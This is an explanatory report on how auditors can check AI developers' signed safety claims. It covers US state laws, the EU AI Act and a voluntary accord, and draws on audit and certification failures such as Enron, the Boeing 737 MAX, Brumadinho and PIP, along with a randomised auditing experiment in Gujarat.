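# How far auditors can rely on AI developers' formal safety attestations

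## What a safety attestation is, who signs it and which laws require it

A safety attestation is a formal, signed statement that a claim about an AI system's safety is true. The companies that build AI models, called developers, make these statements about their own work, and outside examiners make them about developers. Customers, insurers and regulators rely on attestations because they can rarely inspect a model's training or test its safeguards themselves. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on what developers must state. Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to have an outsider check their compliance, starting in 2028. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the US president that includes outside assessments.

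### One claim in three documents

Suppose a developer runs its chatbot behind a filter, a second program that reads each request and blocks those asking for help with biological weapons. The developer claims that the filter works, and the claim turns up in three places. (The example is invented.)

The developer describes a model's dangers and how it handles them in a risk report. There it writes, "Our filter blocked 99% of test requests for help in making biological weapons." Only the developer vouches for this claim. Its staff wrote the test requests, ran them and counted the blocks. Readers can't tell from this sentence whether anyone outside the company saw the results, or how hard the staff tried to get past the filter.

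A certification body, a firm that checks organisations against published standards, then issues a certificate that reads, "The management system for the development and operation of the chatbot conforms to the standard." The certifier is responsible for that statement. Its assessors interviewed staff and sampled records to see whether the developer has a procedure for testing safeguards and follows it. They may never have sent the filter a request, in which case the certificate doesn't cover the 99% figure.

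Finally, a hospital buys access to the chatbot under a contract that says "Supplier shall maintain safeguards against the generation of information on biological weapons." Both parties sign it, possibly without testing anything first. The hospital can claim breach of contract if the filter turns out not to exist, which gives the developer some reason to be careful. But the clause is a promise about conduct, not a report of a finding, and a filter that blocks half of such requests might satisfy it.

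A reader who has all three documents on the desk could easily count three confirmations. There is one measurement, and the developer made it.

### The auditor's vocabulary

A safety claim is a statement by a developer about a model, safeguard or practice that bears on safety and could be true or false. The 99% sentence qualifies, but "We take biosecurity seriously" doesn't, because no test could show it to be wrong. A claim becomes an attestation when somebody formally signs that it is true. The signer might be the developer's head of safety or an accounting firm that has examined the tests, and the difference matters a great deal. A certificate is a narrower document in which an outside body states that an organisation or product met a named standard within a stated scope and period, for example "conformed to the standard at the London office during 2026".

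To audit a claim that a filter "works", an auditor needs criteria, which are a written definition of what working means. The criteria might require the filter to block at least 95 of every 100 requests in a fixed test set. The scope is the set of systems, sites, periods and risks that the examination covered. If the auditor examined the public chatbot, in English, in March, the conclusion doesn't extend to the version that businesses build into their own software, to requests in French, or to the model that replaced it in April. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. The warning is sound, although she runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in careful buyers.

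Auditors can't see everything, so they ask the company's managers to put certain facts in writing, in what is called a management representation. For example, the managers might write, "We have given you the results of every test of the filter that we ran between January and June." The auditor needs this statement because only the managers know whether there are bad results they haven't shared. It is still the developer's word, even after the auditor files it as evidence.

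The auditor's conclusion can also vary in strength. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough to state a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion the filter met the criteria, in all material respects, from January to June." For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and writes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the filter failed the criteria. This second statement is easier to make truthfully when the auditor has examined less.

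A developer's own statement, a customer's check and an auditor's opinion are different things, though sales material tends to treat them as the same. The developer knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from a favourable account. A customer wants the truth but checks for its own purposes, often with a questionnaire that the developer fills in, and has no duty to other customers who are later told that "a major hospital reviewed our safeguards". An auditor checks claims against criteria and evidence and reports a conclusion that others may rely on.

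Evaluators test models or safeguards, and may also be auditors. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, though some assess a company's safety protocols instead. A test score is evidence, but not an opinion that the developer's claim is true. Someone good at testing models may know little about examining a company's controls, and the reverse is also true, as Desai points out. Audits also don't all deserve equal weight, and a proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels ranks them by how little they depend on the developer's word.

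### What developers must state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The governor approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule for new statutes.

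A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the risks of using its models internally, and the use of third parties to assess risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

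A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to use any. It must also comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't, so a developer that promises less has less risk of a penalty. For example, outside testing is voluntary, but it becomes enforceable if the developer writes "an outside laboratory will test each model before release" into its framework.

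SB 53's ban on false statements is the part of the law that applies most directly to attestations. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban doesn't depend on where the statement appears, so if the invented developer's 99% figure were materially false, it would matter little whether it appeared in a risk report, a contract or a sales email. The ban doesn't cover a careless certificate from the certification body, because that body isn't a frontier developer.

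An auditor should know how narrow the ban is before drawing comfort from it:

- It doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so sincere carelessness is no defence, but a reasonable mistake is.
- "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A false claim about, say, the accuracy of medical advice would ordinarily fall outside the ban.
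- The penalty clause covers large frontier developers only. It allows up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same ban on false statements, the same exception to that ban and the same revenue threshold for large developers. Large developers' frameworks must describe "in detail"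 how they handle the ten matters, a phrase that is not in California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York also requires every large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The listed contents are the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it leaves false information in the statement uncorrected, but this fine applies to those details rather than to safety claims. The statement is therefore evidence of who the developer is, not of whether a filter works.

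Neither statute requires a named officer to sign the framework or the transparency report. The company publishes both and faces legal consequences if they are false, but an auditor who wants a person to sign a claim will have to ask for that. Both states also let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years, during which an auditor can at least ask to see it.

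### Who must check

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes a law under which government bodies trust companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but verify their claims. The statute provides limited means of verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue. Employees responsible for managing the relevant risks can take evidence of serious danger or of a violation to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. But SB 53 itself gives no agency a new power to read a developer's test logs or run its models.

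Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which scored an earlier version of the bill in August 2025, lists requirements for auditor integrity and for keeping audit reports for five years. The enacted text has neither. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Some contributors to their report have since taken jobs with a stake in the outcome. According to the report's disclosure, one is now at the Office of Emergency Services, one is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

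Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins note that California and New York law have no such requirement. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, and again only the Attorney General can enforce them.

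According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from transparency to verification. That's fair, but as Carahsoft describes it, the audit checks the developer against its own framework. If the framework requires testing the filter once a year with 50 simple requests, an auditor can find full compliance and learn almost nothing about the risk from biological weapons. When NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations, Illinois had already enacted its audit requirement. The report is still correct if "evaluations" means testing models, which a compliance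 audit need not include.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two other California measures, both about the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Once the register exists, an entry will show that an auditor met the conditions for entry, but not what the auditor did on a given job. The Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts testified at hearings on both measures, presents them as groundwork, and as it describes them, neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent verification organisations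 and recommend legislation, so the earliest result would be a bill in 2027.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to NPR, the act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. Providers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models as a way to show compliance. Those that sign also commit to independent external evaluation, with exceptions, including one for a provider that searches early and finds nobody qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under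 Article 101, the grounds for a fine include giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a formal request for information. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, the maximum fine is several hundred times the American maximums.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, empower an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they do, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

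Because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company can choose between an opinion against criteria and a set of test results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai adds that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with examinations of very different depth. The accord has no penalty of its own, but a signatory that falsely announced a clean outside assessment of its biosecurity controls could still violate the California ban, because the announcement would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

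### The federal bill

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which made it uncertain whether the Illinois audit requirement would stand. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days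 later that the full revised text was not yet out.

On 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes by early January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier developers but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. For now, an auditor should give the bill no weight and should treat a developer's statement that it is "FRONTIER Act compliant" as a claim with no criteria to test it against.

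The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who makes the statement | Who must check it | From when | Penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developer; no officer's signature required | No outsider | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer; no officer's signature required | No outsider | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
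| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, then its auditor | Independent auditor, every year | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | General penalty for violations: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No new developer statement | State sets standards for auditors and registers them | Enacted 2026 | No developer statement to penalise |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; a study | Nobody yet | Enacted 2026 | None |
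| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | AI Office; outside evaluators recommended | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to formal requests |
| White House accord | Company | Outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | None in the accord |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developer, if enacted | Independent auditor, if enacted | Not law | Not law |

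## How other high-risk industries check a signed safety claim

The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 will have few AI audits to learn from. Accountants, aviation regulators, nuclear inspectors and certification firms have checked signed claims for decades, and each group has at some point accepted a document it should have rejected. Many of their current rules are responses to those failures.

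### Financial audit

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant checks them before investors rely on them. The accountant must also get a signed letter from the managers containing their formal statements, known as management representations. The rules for that letter are detailed enough for an AI auditor to copy. The international rules are in ISA 580, which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) adapts for Ireland. The American rules are in AS 2805, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

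Under ISA 580, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Before the audit, the managers accept in writing that they are responsible for the accounts and for giving the auditor all relevant information and access.
2. The auditor tests the accounts, for example by tracing a sample of invoices or asking a bank to confirm a balance.
3. At the end, the managers sign a letter confirming that they have done what they agreed to do and have recorded every transaction. Its date must be as close as practicable to the date of the audit report, and not after it.
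4. The auditor compares the letter with the other evidence. If the two conflict and further work doesn't settle the matter, the auditor has to reconsider the managers' integrity, and with it the reliability of everything else they have said.

In the PCAOB's model letter, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign to confirm, among other things, that they have given the auditor the minutes of board meetings, know of no fraud or allegation of fraud affecting the company, and have disclosed any side agreements. They may sign "to the best of our knowledge and belief". ISA 580 allows an auditor to accept that wording from people with the right responsibilities and knowledge, and to ask them to confirm that they made suitable inquiries first.

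An auditor can't finish without this letter, but under ISA 580 it is never enough on its own for any matter it covers, and a reliable letter doesn't allow the auditor to test less. The American standard, set by the PCAOB, also calls representations "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. If the managers of the hypothetical chatbot developer signed for their 99% figure but refused to show the auditor the logs, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one under the American standard, however senior the signatories. If managers refuse to sign at all, the American standard rules out a clean opinion, and ISA 580 requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion if the missing statements are the basic ones about the accounts and access.

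Signed letters did not protect investors in Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had reviewed. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In 2006, a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, of several crimes, including making false statements to auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' reports. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, but the audited company still pays its auditor.

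PCAOB inspections show how often a signed audit opinion lacks support. Inspectors check whether the auditor's file held enough appropriate evidence for the opinion when the firm signed it. If it didn't, the audit goes into Part I.A of the inspection report. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026.

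| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes such a deficiency at one consumer-goods company. Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the revenue, and one of its samples was too small. The accounts may still have been right, but inspectors usually can't tell because they see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, not its books.

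Inspectors chose 48 of Deloitte's 64 audits because they looked risky and 12 at random, and all three deficient audits came from the risk-based group, so these percentages don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient. The PCAOB also warns against comparing years, because what it inspects changes from year to year. Smaller firms seem to do worse. Across all the firms it inspects, the PCAOB put the deficiency rate at 39% for 2024, down from 46%, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025.

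The fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8% may reflect changes in the inspector as much as in the firms. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) whether audits improved or the regulator became more lenient. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. He puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000, but this doesn't show whether inspectors chose different audits or judged them differently. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The four inspection reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove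 findings, but he calls this speculation, and the law keeps the process secret. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports the opposite trend abroad. The international forum of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with problems in its 2025 survey than a year earlier. The 8% is therefore weak evidence that a large firm's signature has become more than twice as reliable in a year. The figure also comes from a mature profession with detailed criteria and an inspector. AI auditors have neither, so there is little reason to assume that they do better.

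### Aircraft certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner meets its safety regulations before it certifies the design. It has too few engineers to make every finding itself, so Congress lets it delegate some to the manufacturer's own staff.

An aircraft manufacturer, such as Boeing, and the FAA first agree which regulations apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA then decides which findings of compliance to make itself. It delegates the rest to a unit it has authorised inside the company, where selected employees, who are paid by the manufacturer, examine the evidence and sign on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the certificate for the whole design.

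The arrangement failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

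A review team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had given different groups fragments of information about the system. A Boeing pilot's internal messages later led to questions about what the company had told the FAA. Staff in the delegated unit also reported pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

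In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the terms on which the FAA can use it for airliners:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including the design and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew.
- The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise and counter a wrong MCAS command within seconds.
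- The FAA must approve the individual employees who make delegated findings and give them an FAA adviser to contact.
- A company supervisor who interferes with those employees' work faces civil penalties, and manufacturers' staff gained protection as whistleblowers.

The act also set up an expert panel on manufacturers' safety culture, which found in February 2024 that Boeing's senior management and the rest of its staff saw that culture differently. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Better findings about the aircraft's design wouldn't have caught this manufacturing fault.

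Like Boeing, AI developers have their own staff run most of their safety tests. But no regulator chose those staff, told them which findings it would make itself, or made it an offence for a manager to pressure them. An auditor can still use the act as a guide and ask who approved the people who signed the test results, what happens to an employee who refuses to sign, and whether anyone outside the company examined the most important assumption, such as how attackers will behave.

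### Safety cases

Some industries require the operator to make a safety case rather than pass a list of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator looks for weaknesses in that argument.

The operator of a British nuclear plant starts its safety case with a broad claim, such as "We can shut the reactor down and cool it after any foreseeable fault." It divides this into smaller claims about pumps, power supplies and staff, and supports each one with calculations, tests or operating records. It also writes down its assumptions and turns them into operating limits, such as a maximum temperature. Company reviewers who didn't write the case then check it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines selected parts and can withhold permission to operate. The operator must keep the case current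 and review it periodically, usually every ten years.

Britain's armed forces also used safety cases for aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger.

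Three organisations put their names to the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without establishing that it was safe. *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009 by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. BAE Systems, the contractor that wrote most of the case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team failed to supervise either company properly.

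The ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. It also made named senior officers personally responsible for the risks to life in their fleets. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft rather than by consultants. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", because a team that sets out to write a "safety case" may look only for evidence of safety.

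Safety cases suit AI better than a fixed checklist because a developer can use one to address new dangers that no standard covers yet. But a developer can easily write one that looks sound and isn't, without meaning to mislead anyone. An auditor who receives a safety case should count the hazards that were still unresolved when the developer signed it, and ask each reviewer what they read and what they rejected. If writing the case changed neither the model nor its safeguards, the auditor should find out why.

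### Certificates from private bodies

Governments and customers often leave checking to private firms that earn fees from the organisations they check. This can go wrong even when the certifier is well known and technically competent, as it did with TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, two firms from the German TÜV family of inspection companies.

Brazilian law required mining companies to file regular declarations that their waste dams were stable. A consultant inspected the dam, read its instruments, calculated its stability and signed the declaration if the result was acceptable. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed declarations in June and September 2018 for the mining company Vale's dam at Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people.

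TÜV SÜD's engineers knew the margin was thin. They had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, which is the strength holding the dam together divided by the force pushing it apart. At 1.0 a dam is on the point of failure. An expert panel convened by Vale recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD accepted 1.05 as the minimum. Investigators later obtained an email that a TÜV SÜD engineer had sent to colleagues in May 2018, saying that the dam would probably not meet the requirement and that, strictly speaking, they couldn't sign. He expected Vale to pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign anyway. They signed the following month. Prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

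The declaration showed only that a qualified engineer considered the dam stable. The safety factor, the choice of 1.05 and the argument about signing were in other documents. An auditor who receives a certificate for an AI system should therefore ask for the measured result, the pass mark, and the date the pass mark was set.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required an approved private body to assess the manufacturer's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, never inspected the business records and never had the implants tested, so it had no test result that could contradict PIP's declaration. Purchase records might have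 exposed the fraud by showing that PIP bought too little medical gel to fill its implants. By the time French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

The court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine records or test products, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. By then the EU had changed its rules, which now require certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

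Mining companies, investors and the United Nations Environment Programme responded to the Brumadinho dam collapse with a global standard for waste dams in 2020. It requires independent safety reviews, at least every five years for the most dangerous dams, and bars the same contractor from doing two in a row. It also calls for a named executive to be accountable for the dams' safety. The standard is voluntary, and the mine owner still pays for the review. Surprise visits and changes of reviewer make problems harder to hide, but the reviewer still wants to win the client's next contract.

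### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. Each country declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct, meaning the declared material is there, and complete, meaning the country has no undeclared material.

To check correctness, inspectors treat a plant much as an accountant treats a warehouse. They count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. Then they calculate the material unaccounted for:

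*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock*

If a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 95 kg left. If inspectors measure 94.2 kg, they must decide whether measurement error could explain the 0.8 kg unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a nuclear explosive, so even small percentage errors matter at a large plant.

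This arithmetic can't detect a plant that the country never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had left a large secret uranium enrichment programme out of its declaration. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting.

In 1992, North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples from the equipment, and laboratory analysis suggested several operations over a period of years. When the agency asked to see two waste sites that might settle the question, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never measured the missing plutonium, but they had reason to doubt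 the declaration because the physical traces didn't fit it and North Korea had refused access to the sites.

In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with undeclared activity. Countries that accept it must describe much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. They also use satellite images and trade information to look for anything the country left out.

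For a country with only the older type of agreement, the agency concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It concludes that *all* nuclear material did so only if the Additional Protocol is also in force and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. AI auditors could adopt the same distinction now. "The developer accurately reported the 20 tests it gave us" is a much weaker conclusion than "The developer gave us every test it ran", and a reader should be able to see which one the auditor reached.

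### The Gujarat experiment

Most evidence on how to improve outside checks comes from disasters, which makes it hard to know whether a change worked. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an exception, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how one group of factories was audited and compared the results with a group that kept the old system.

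From 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them.

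The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were due for an audit by a private firm. The researchers assigned half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
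- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched these repeat measurements.

The team also ordered surprise repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. In 29% of audits, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they looked compliant without standing out. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

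Factories under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audit visit, and average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, which is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. The reform was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI because a second team could measure the same chimney two weeks later and the regulator was ready to punish a bad reading.

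Even so, this is the best evidence in this section on who should choose and pay the checker. Gujarat already had auditor certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence when 29% of audits gave false passes. A developer that cites its auditor's qualifications and rotation policy as evidence of independence is therefore relying on safeguards that did not prevent those false passes.

### What AI auditors can borrow

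Auditors can adopt some of these practices simply by insisting on them. They can ask two executives to sign a representation letter, refuse a clean opinion when the developer blocks a test, and record the pass mark before seeing any results. Other practices need institutions that don't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but the inspection results above support the proposal. Outsiders know that even experienced auditors sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence because inspectors check their files.

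The lack of agreed criteria is a harder problem. A Gujarat auditor compares a reading with a legal limit. For airliners, the usual target for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. But there is no agreement on what share of dangerous requests an AI filter must block, or how hard the tester must try to get past it. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are at an early stage, and that a developer can strongly influence an assessment's timing and scope. They want auditors to be able to define the criteria instead of accepting the developer's. Brumadinho suggests that auditors should also fix those criteria before knowing the result.

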